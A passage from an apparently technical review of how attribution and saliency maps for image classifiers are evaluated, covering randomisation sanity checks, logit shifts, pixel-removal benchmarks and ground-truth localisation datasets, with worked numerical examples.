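where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is near zero as well. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would pass with almost perfect marks. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

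The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't either, whatever the weights above. Skip connections preserve even more of the behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the map hardly changed, but the 1,000 logits also still correlated clearly with their old values.

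Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of units whose outputs pass through random weights into a single unit above. If the groups are the same size and one has activations at least five times as strong, their formula puts the chance that the weaker group contributes more at about 6 per cent or less, given that the stronger group's contribution is positive. Areas where the last intact layer is strongly active will therefore usually stay bright in a faithful map.

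These arguments show that a faithful map can keep some of its structure after randomisation. They do not explain why the maps for two different classes have an SSIM close to 1, because swapping the class leaves the weights unchanged. Grass that no layer responds to should be dark in both maps, but the maps should differ on the cat and the dog. Success in the blurring test does not answer the objection either. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so blurring its outlines lowers the score even if the map would have marked the same outlines for any other class.

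A map can thus be good at finding the areas the network responds to but bad at separating the evidence for different classes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that methods such as Guided Backpropagation recover the input information used in the decision rather than score the inputs.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld object to the choice of images because an MNIST digit is the only object in its picture, so maps of a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right answer is only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation maps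 highlighted the correct object for each network and looked different from those of a random network. In another task, they placed two small photographs together and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of classes. When the photographs showed an espresso and a baboon, the map marked only the espresso.

These example maps show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network. They don't show that it separates classes, because each map comes from a network trained for one task, and training can change the early layers that such maps depend on. Testing for class separation would take a single network with both "espresso" and "baboon" among its classes, and a map for each. Yona and Greenfeld conclude, more modestly, that the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the test on suitable tasks, so it may be too weak to distinguish between them.

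### Repaired tests, and how to read a result

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomisation test) uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

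(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights.

One common measure of complexity is entropy, which is high when a map spreads its attributions evenly. If the trained network's map has 100 pixels and divides the attribution equally among 10 of them, its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. If the random network's map covers all 100 equally, its entropy is 4.61 and the test score is 1. A method that produces noise for both networks scores about 0, so it no longer gets the best score. The test also takes much less computation than the original, which is why *REPEAT* (2024), a study of uncertainty in explanations, uses it instead.

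*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), an earlier workshop version, reports that both repairs make the results more reliable. However, Efficient MPRT can miss a complete change in the map. If randomisation moved all the attributions from one set of 10 pixels to a different set of 10, the score would be 0.

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to decide whether the weights affect the map, and not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because a method that passes is not just an edge detector but could still be producing noise. A failure is serious if signed maps stay nearly identical after every layer has been randomised, since such maps can't help anyone find a fault in the network. A failure means much less if the comparison used absolute values, or if only one layer was randomised in a network with skip connections. In those cases it helps to check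 first how much the logits changed. If the goal is to explain why the network chose one class over another, nearly identical maps for two clearly different classes are a better reason to reject a method than any randomisation score.

### The part of a logit that decides nothing

A gradient map can pass the randomisation tests and still describe something that has no effect on the classification. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) start from the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it adds its gradient, ∇g, to the gradient map of every class.

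Suppose a classifier has two logits:

cat = 2x₁

dog = x₂

At the input (1, 1), the logits are 2 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0). Now add g(x) = 4x₂ − x₁ to both:

cat = x₁ + 4x₂

dog = −x₁ + 5x₂

The logits are now 5 and 4. They still differ by 1, and the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every input. But the gradient of the cat logit is now (1, 4), so x₂ is now the most important feature and appears to support "cat", even though raising x₂ makes "cat" less likely in both classifiers.

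The shift can also make the class-swap test unreliable. Before the shift, the gradients for cat and dog were (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Afterwards they are (1, 4) and (−1, 5), with a cosine similarity of 0.90. A high similarity between two gradient maps may therefore come from a large shared part of the logits.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent such a function from arising, even if nobody adds it on purpose. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that softmax cancels any shift, so training doesn't push a classifier to relate shifts systematically to the image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients still look meaningful in practice because a logit partly measures how typical the image is of its class, which is different from measuring what separates that class from the others. The gradient maps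 became clearer and more explanatory when they trained networks to match the distribution of real images more closely, and less so when they weakened the match.

The simplest remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, such as cat minus dog. The shared function cancels, so the gradient is (2, −1) for both versions of the classifier. Within a linear region the difference is affine, like each logit, so the earlier points about exact gradients still hold. With many classes, one can subtract the average of all the logits from the one being explained. For LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, subtracting one class's map from the other's doesn't help much, because the two maps are nearly the same.

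Explaining the probability also removes the shift, but it leaves almost no gradient to display when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the gradient is (2, −1) multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "cat". That factor falls from 0.20 at p = 0.73 to 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. This drawback matters less when someone removes pixels and measures the effect on the output. For such tests, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

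## Scoring maps by removing parts of the input

If a map ranks the parts of an image correctly, removing the highest-ranked parts should lower the network's output faster than removing parts at random. Most faithfulness benchmarks use this idea, and researchers often cite them to argue that a new attribution method beats older ones. These benchmarks don't require people to judge the maps, but someone has to choose what replaces the removed parts, and that choice can reverse the result.

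### The first comparison

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for colour photographs. An earlier test had switched single black-and-white pixels to the opposite value, and researchers still call such tests pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues worked with small squares instead:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by their attributions.
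2. Fill the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the network's output for the class it originally predicted.
3. Continue down the ranking until 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, are random.
4. Average the drop in output over all steps and all images.

If fₖ is the output after k squares and L is the number of squares, the result for one image is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f₀ − fₖ), with k running from 0 to L.

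AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. Suppose we remove two squares, the more important one first, and the output falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.4. The AOPC is the average drop from the original output, (0 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3. If we remove the less important square first and the output falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.4, the AOPC is only 0.2.

Samek and colleagues scored three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. LRP did best on all three. Deconvolution, which passes the output backwards through the network's filters and discards negative values at each ReLU, came second. Gradient sensitivity came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than removing parts of the image in random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs differ from the network's training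 images, so the gradient describes the network's behaviour on inputs it was not properly trained for.

LRP has often continued to rank above the gradient in later removal tests, including the blurring test of Binder and colleagues. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) reports rankings from four versions of pixel flipping. LRP ranks above the gradient in all four, while Integrated Gradients comes first in two and last in the other two.

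The conclusion that LRP explains decisions better has held up less well. Replacing a square of the image with random colours is a large change, while the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. Pixel flipping also used only maps for the predicted class, so it could not show that one of their LRP settings, the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1, barely distinguishes between classes.

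### What each test removes and measures

Researchers have since developed several other removal tests. These are their usual forms:

| Test | What it removes | What replaces it | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | The highest-ranked squares, one after another | Random colours | Average drop in output (higher is better) |
| Deletion | The highest-ranked pixels, until none are left | Zero | Average remaining output (lower is better) |
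| Insertion | Everything at first, then it restores the highest-ranked pixels | A blurred copy of the image | Average output (higher is better) |
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets of n features | Zero | How well the attributions in a set predict the drop |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Whatever the user chooses | Squared error in predicting the change (lower is better) |
| ROAR | The highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image | A constant colour | Accuracy of a network retrained on these images (lower is better) |
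| ROAD | The highest-ranked pixels of the test images | A noisy blend of neighbouring pixels | Accuracy of the original network (lower is better) |

Insertion is the same as deleting pixels from least to most important, with the steps in reverse, provided both use the same replacement for deleted pixels. For example, restoring the 10 most important of 100 pixels gives the same image as deleting the 90 least important.

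Both tests depend only on the order of the attributions, whereas Sensitivity-n and Infidelity also depend on their size. Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n as a generalisation of completeness. A map satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the drop in score when those n features are set to zero. Real maps seldom satisfy this exactly, so researchers usually report the correlation between the sums and the drops over many random sets.

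Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, uses a random change I, which turns the input x into x − I:

Infidelity = average of (Σᵢ Iᵢ·Rᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attributions have to be rates, like gradients. Contributions, such as those from Integrated Gradients, must first be divided by each feature's distance from the baseline.

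The ReLU network from the earlier examples, f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how these tests work. At (4, 1) its score is 5, and there are three ways of replacing features with zero:

| Removed | Actual drop | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
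| Mean squared error | – | 1.67 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Occlusion exactly predicts the drop in output from removing each input alone, so it satisfies Sensitivity-1. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy Sensitivity-2. No map can satisfy both properties, because the drops from removing each input alone add up to 8, while removing the two together lowers the output by 5.

The last row gives the Infidelity when the three removals are equally likely, and the Shapley value has the lowest. If the random changes were small enough to stay within the linear region, the gradient would have an Infidelity of zero. Which method has the lowest Infidelity therefore depends partly on the choice of change.

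ROAR and ROAD try to solve a different problem, which is that the output may fall because the altered image looks strange rather than because it has lost information. Networks rarely see photographs with random or black patches during training. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain" (Hooker et al., 2019), removes the same share of pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the result, so that the patches are familiar to it. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels were not necessary for the task.

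ROAR retrains the network after removing the pixels a map marks, so its score reflects the data more than the original network. Suppose cows always stand on grass and the original network recognises them by their heads. A correct map marks the heads, but a network retrained on images without the heads can learn to use the grass and stay accurate, so the map scores badly. ROAR also needs a new training run for every method and every share of pixels removed.

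ROAD, or "remove and debias", keeps the original network. Rong and colleagues proposed it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, partly because existing tests gave conflicting rankings and could require too much computation to be practical. ROAD also reduces the information that the shape of the removed area reveals. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a dog and the test paints them grey, a dog-shaped patch remains. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours, which makes that outline harder to see.

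### How the replacement reverses a ranking

Even a linear model with two features can give opposite rankings. Take f = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (4, 1), where the score is 7. Replacing the features with zero costs 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. If we replace them with their means, say 3 and 0, the costs are 1 and 3. These are the scores at each step of deletion, with the average in brackets:

| Order | Replacement: zero | Replacement: means |
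|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 7, 3, 0 (3.33) | 7, 6, 3 (5.33) |
| x₂ first | 7, 4, 0 (3.67) | 7, 4, 3 (4.67) |

A lower score is better, so x₁ should be removed first when the replacement is zero, and x₂ when the replacements are the means. The Gradient×Input map, (4, 3), scores better on the first test, and the gradient map, (1, 3), on the second. Integrated Gradients would get the best score on both if its baseline matched the replacement each time. A benchmark can therefore favour a method because both rest on the same assumption about absent features.

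Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, extend this to all linear models. They prove that Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which hides random parts of the image and averages the outputs) all get the best possible deletion score when removed features are replaced with zero. All four rank the features of a linear model by weight times value.

Their second proposition covers a test that adds noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to a feature instead of removing it. They conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal, but this appears to be backwards. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so in the example it raises the score by 0.5 through x₁ and by 1.5 through x₂. Changing x₁ first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, but the gradient ranks x₂ first. Their broader point still holds, because the best order now depends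 only on the weights and not on the feature values.

### Fifteen methods and eleven replacements

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 images. They tried 11 replacements for the removed parts of each image, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement that one could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

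The insertion ranking was much steadier, but that may not be a reason to prefer it. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by how far the network's internal activations were from those of the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones.

The difference comes from where each test starts. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the replacement, and a method does well if it quickly restores enough of the photograph for the network to work normally. According to Picard and colleagues, this is why the replacement has so little influence on the insertion ranking. The ranking's steadiness is therefore weak evidence that it is right. The insertion ranking was also less steady on a vision transformer.

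A good replacement would remove information and still leave an image like those the network was trained on. None of the 11 replacements did both well, and those that removed more information also made the images more unusual. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images made only of the replacement, it assigned several of them to a class with high confidence, so it didn't treat those replacements as empty.

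The choice of colour also affects how much a replacement hides. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring image segments and finds that filling each segment with its own mean colour hides less from the network than using one colour for all segments. The gap widens as segments get smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform.

Whether a replacement works also depends on how the network was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s that were trained differently. The standard one lost confidence when patches were filled with the dataset's average colour, whereas the other, trained with more elaborate alterations of its images, stayed confident even with much of the image covered.

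Image generators such as diffusion models can fill the gaps more realistically. Blücher and colleagues found that the network's output stayed highest under random removal when diffusion models filled the gaps, which they take as a sign of reliability. But Picard and colleagues point out that a generator can put back the evidence it is supposed to remove. For example, a classifier may recognise huskies by the snow behind them. If that snow is removed, a generator will fill the gap with more snow, so the output will hardly change and a map that correctly marked the snow will get a poor score.

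Picard and colleagues instead construct a separate replacement image for each network. They adjust the image until all the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero, while keeping each spatial frequency at its average strength in real photographs. These images removed more information than the other replacements and stayed closer to the training images. Picard and colleagues did not show that using them makes the ranking of methods more accurate, and a patch cut from a neutral image may not be neutral inside a photograph.

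### Does combining the two directions help?

Blücher and colleagues propose a simpler repair. They noticed that the results depend on how quickly the output falls when patches disappear in random order. If it collapses almost at once, deletion has little room to separate good maps from bad ones, because every order lowers the output quickly. If it hardly falls, insertion has little room. They therefore subtract one from the other:

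SRG = average output for insertion − average output for deletion

The letters stand for "symmetric relevance gain". Both averages use the same replacement, and a random order scores zero.

They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements, four patch sizes and the two ResNet-50s. Deletion produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods and insertion produced 23. SRG produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005 with SRG, 0.011 with deletion and 0.013 with insertion.

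These are the SRG scores for the standard ResNet-50 with 25 patches per image, using a simple algorithm that fills each gap from its surroundings:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour as replacement | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.33 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
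| Gradient×Input, absolute values | 0.19 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.05 |

Matching the replacement to the test improved the result by 0.07, but Shapley values still came first without it, which suggests that the replacement doesn't decide everything. The last two rows show how much it matters how attributions are merged. Blücher and colleagues averaged the pixel attributions within each patch, so positive and negative values could cancel. The LRP result also can't come from using the ε rule with a tiny ε in every layer, since that version of LRP nearly matches Gradient×Input.

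Picard and colleagues then tried SRG with 12 methods and 10 replacements, and found that its rankings were as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because the replacements used in that earlier study removed too little information.

Linear models suggest a more basic reason. In these models, the score after removing some features plus the score after removing all the others always equals the original score plus the score of the fully replaced input. The insertion average is therefore a constant minus the deletion average, so SRG ranks methods exactly as deletion does. In the two-feature example, removing x₁ first gives an SRG of +0.33 with zero as the replacement and −0.67 with the means. SRG corrects for how fast the output falls overall, but not for a replacement that changes which feature matters more.

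### A method trained on the test

The number of removal steps can also change which method scores best. In pixel flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. A test that stops early would favour it more than one that continues. Removing scattered pixels may also disrupt the network more than removing a connected area. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the fall in output reflects both the effect of isolated pixels and the loss of information.

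*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2020) found that removal scores are sensitive to what replaces the removed parts, the number of steps and the direction of removal. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) cite this finding in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, but still treat a good score as a goal and train a second network to produce maps that achieve it.

Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged. In each training step, it keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. It then adjusts the second network so that the classifier's probability for its original class goes up. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others, subtracting the deletion average (with zeros) from the insertion average (with blur). These are some of the results for the two networks in their study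 that use ReLUs:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 |

Ra-NEM ranked first on ResNet-50 and two other networks but only fifth on VGG-16. Its high scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the test uses two of the replacements Ra-NEM was trained on. Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM needs to replace only 17 per cent of a ResNet-50 image to change the predicted class, compared with 24 per cent for RISE. That test also replaces parts of the image with zeros, so it isn't an independent check either.

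Optimising for these curves can produce any ranking that changes the output, including one that exploits the network's odd reactions to black or blurred pixels. As more methods train on the curves, a slightly better score will be weaker evidence that a map is faithful in any broader sense. But optimising directly for the score is a reasonable way to find which pixels preserve the prediction when everything else is blurred.

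Ra-NEM, which is trained for this test, also provides a score to compare other maps against. On ResNet-50, the gradient's score is less than two thirds of Ra-NEM's, which is more informative than the gradient's rank. Ra-NEM's score is only a lower limit on the best achievable score, since RISE scored far higher than Ra-NEM on VGG-16.

Even a perfect optimiser could not always find a ranking that is best at every step. Suppose feature A alone gives a score of 2, features B and C together give 5, and neither B nor C adds anything without the other. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C. A ranking that puts A first can't have B and C as its top two, so no ranking is best at both steps. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are likely in real networks.

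### Running a test that others can check

The freedom in these tests makes it easy to obtain a favourable result, on purpose or by accident. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings can alter the outcome considerably, and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one. A removal test is much easier to check if its report covers these points:

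1. **The network and the output.** Publish the exact weights, because two versions of ResNet-50 can react differently to the same replacement. State the class and whether the test records a logit, a probability or accuracy.
2. **The maps.** Give each method's settings, including its baseline, the rule for merging colour channels and whether the ranking uses absolute values.
3. **The removal.** State the size and shape of the patches, the number of steps and the share of the image removed by the end.
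4. **The replacement.** Choose it to fit the question before seeing any scores. For a tumour, that could be healthy tissue. Then repeat the test with at least two replacements that hide information in different ways, and show some altered images.
5. **Controls.** Include several random orders and a map that ignores the network, such as an edge detector. Blücher and colleagues found that random orders beat established methods when the replacement was unreliable, so a failure here may be the fault of the test. Also report the output for a fully replaced image.
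6. **The full results.** Show the curves for both directions as well as their averages, because curves can cross. Report on how many images each method beat the others, since an average can hide a ranking that changes from one image to the next.
7. **Separate data.** If anyone trained or tuned a method on removal scores, test it on new images and with a replacement it has not used before.

If the ranking of two methods changes between replacements that both suit the question, the test has not shown that either method is better. If only one replacement suits the question, its result still counts, but researchers should state the replacement in their claim, as in "more faithful when healthy tissue replaces the tumour", so that others can check it.

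## Scoring maps where the right answer is known

Removal tests run the network on altered images, and many of their problems come from the alterations. Localisation tests use unaltered images and check whether the attributions fall in the right place. With ordinary photographs, researchers usually treat the area inside the object's outline as the right place. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest pixel falls inside the outline. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that a map that always marks the centre of the image does well at this game. The outline may also mark the wrong place if the classifier relies on the background. Several groups have therefore built datasets in which they decide which parts of the image the network has to use.

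### Synthetic scenes

Each CLEVR-XAI image shows 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network has to answer a written question about the image, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For the 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on one object, so a good map should mark that object. Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which combines a small convolutional ReLU network with a recurrent network that processes the question. The full network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly.

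The maps were scored on mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K top-ranked pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target.

| Method, at its best setting | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0) with a special rule for the input pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
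| LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0) in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Arras and colleagues chose each method's best setting using the same right answers they scored it against. The choice of setting matters a great deal for some methods. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with a black one, and LRP did very poorly with the ε rule in every layer. Someone working with ordinary photographs has no right answers to choose settings by, so their maps may be much worse than those scored in the table.

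Mass accuracy also depended on how the colour channels were merged. Squaring the attributions, which concentrates a map on its highest values, usually gave the best result. If a map has one value of 3 inside the target and one value of 1 outside, its mass accuracy is 0.75 before squaring and 0.9 after. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the original attribution was on the object.

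The good results for LRP-αβ and Guided Backpropagation seem to contradict Sixt and colleagues, who found that these methods lose information about the class. Arras and colleagues suggest that the loss may only become serious in networks much deeper than their own, which has 12 layers. The good results may also arise because the question enters the network well before the last layer and changes the activations used to propagate relevance backward. A map can then highlight the cyan sphere whether it is computed for the answer "metal" or the answer "rubber". The benchmark scores only the map for the predicted answer, so it doesn't test whether the two maps would differ.

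### Mosaics and removable parts

Image mosaics test class separation more directly. The grid pointing game arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for one class falls in that class's cell. In a 3 × 3 grid, a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1/9. In *Focus!* (2021), Arias-Duart and colleagues used mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class being explained. They compared six methods on several convolutional networks and found LRP and Grad-CAM reliable, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave similar maps regardless of the class being explained.

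These tests assume that the evidence for a class comes from its own cell. This may not be true, because the last layers of a classifier combine information from the whole mosaic. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) also warn in *FunnyBirds* that a grid of photographs may be unlike anything in the training data.

Hesse and colleagues built their own benchmark from computer-generated birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of parts. They removed parts at random from half of the training images, so the network is trained on some birds without beaks. This avoids the main weakness of the removal tests, because a beak can be removed without putting a grey square or blurred patch in its place.

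The right answer for a bird comes from removing each of its five parts in turn and recording how far the logit falls. The first test correlates the order of these drops with the order of the attributions. A second test uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should favour the parts that belong to it, and guessing would succeed half the time.

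These are the results for two ReLU networks, after converting the published scores to ordinary rank correlations:

| Method | VGG16: correlation with the drops | VGG16: correct species | ResNet-50: correlation with the drops | ResNet-50: correct species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
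| Gradient×Input | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Most maps separate the species well but rank the parts poorly. On ResNet-50, which classified nearly every bird correctly, no correlation in the table exceeds 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may not rank the parts reliably, or that one number per part may be too simple to describe the network.

The second reason is plausible, because a few parts are often enough to identify a species. If either the tail or the wings would be enough, removing one may have little effect while the other remains. The benchmark also defines the right answer as the effect of removing one part. By that standard, in the two-input network from earlier, occlusion would get a perfect correlation at (4, 1), while a correct Integrated Gradients map would get the order wrong.

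### Making the network use the planted feature

A planted answer is only right if the network relies on it. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which a network can only answer by looking at the object. They found that the three best methods scored about the same on these questions as on all simple questions, and concluded that the network generally concentrates on the target. But this check uses attribution maps to establish the answer that is then used to judge them. It would be more convincing to repaint or move the other objects and see whether the network's answer changes.

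Other benchmarks had a more serious problem, because they could count a correct map as wrong. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) trained networks on images with planted objects and backgrounds, and found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to mark features that should matter little. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network may ignore a planted object if the background predicts the label perfectly. They also tested a dataset by Adebayo and colleagues (2020) in which the background reveals whether the animal is a dog or a bird. A network trained on it was accurate when shown only the background, and also when shown only the animal. A map that marks the animal could therefore be right, although the benchmark counts it as wrong.

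Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making everything except the planted feature useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random. The birds now say nothing about the label.
2. Alter part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its hue.
3. Train a network and keep it only if its accuracy on new images is above 95 per cent.

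Such accuracy is practically impossible by chance on 200 test images, so the network must use the alteration. In images without the alteration, the right answer still includes the area where it would appear, because a missing watermark is also evidence.

They trained 100 ResNet-34s, and 70 passed. A correct map should put almost all of its attribution in the altered area, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP put an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. The maps were often better at highlighting a watermark than the place where one was missing.

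Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were. SHAP gave watermarks more attribution when their font was larger, and no method reliably found the less visible alterations. This makes the maps less useful for finding flaws in a dataset, since people can usually see large watermarks without help.

Their standard may be slightly too strict, though. High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but its score may also depend on other features. Suppose the score is 10 with a watermark and −10 without one, plus an amount between −3 and 3 that depends on the background. The sign of the score is always right, yet a faithful map could give the background 3/13, or 23 per cent, of the attribution. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data. The paper acknowledges that the resulting networks and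 images look primitive compared with real ones.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the gradient in a similar way in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit and the other a pattern that is the same for every class. An accurate network must rely on the digit, but the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block. The gradients of networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image also concentrated on the digit.

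Photographs have no planted answer, so Shah and colleagues used retraining to find out which pixels are informative. They trained one set of networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. When the gradients came from normally trained classifiers, the first set was often no more accurate than the second. Like ROAR, this method tests the dataset more than the original network.

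The gradient could be correct despite the BlockMNIST result. A network that can detect a digit in either block can have the same weights for both, and then its gradient is the same in both. The gradient in the block without a digit correctly describes how the output would change if someone began to draw one there, but it is a poor guide to which block contains the evidence in this image.

### Do the rankings agree?

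The benchmarks share only a few methods, and the ranking of those methods differs from one benchmark to another. Each FunnyBirds score below is the average of the two scores described above and a third, which measures whether the parts that a map marks are enough to preserve the prediction.

| Benchmark | Network | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy | Relation Network | LRP-αβ (0.85), Integrated Gradients (0.71) | Gradient×Input (0.43), Grad-CAM (0.09) |
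| FunnyBirds | VGG16 | Grad-CAM (0.86), Integrated Gradients (0.85) | Gradient×Input (0.69) |
| FunnyBirds | ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients (0.81) | Grad-CAM (0.69), Gradient×Input (0.64) |
| Random labels with planted alterations | ResNet-34 | SHAP | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Focus | Several convolutional networks | LRP, Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |

Integrated Gradients scored higher than Gradient×Input wherever both were tested, as expected from its more accurate treatment of switching ReLUs. Grad-CAM's rank ranges from last to first. Its coarse maps may lower its score on CLEVR-XAI, where many objects are small. When Arras and colleagues kept only large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, although a random map would also score higher on large targets.

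The disagreement about Integrated Gradients is harder to explain. Its maps hardly depended on the class in the mosaics, yet they identified the right species in 98 per cent of cases on ResNet-50. The treatment of signs may contribute, since Hesse and colleagues found that taking absolute values lowered this figure to 86 per cent. They suggest that negative attributions help to mark what doesn't belong to a class. The benchmarks also use different networks and images, so a ranking from one may not hold for a reader's own network.

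### A feature that the network needs but that doesn't predict the label

Even complete knowledge of the data and the network may not settle what a map should mark. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is a disturbance unrelated to it, such as the varying brightness of a scan. The network receives

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

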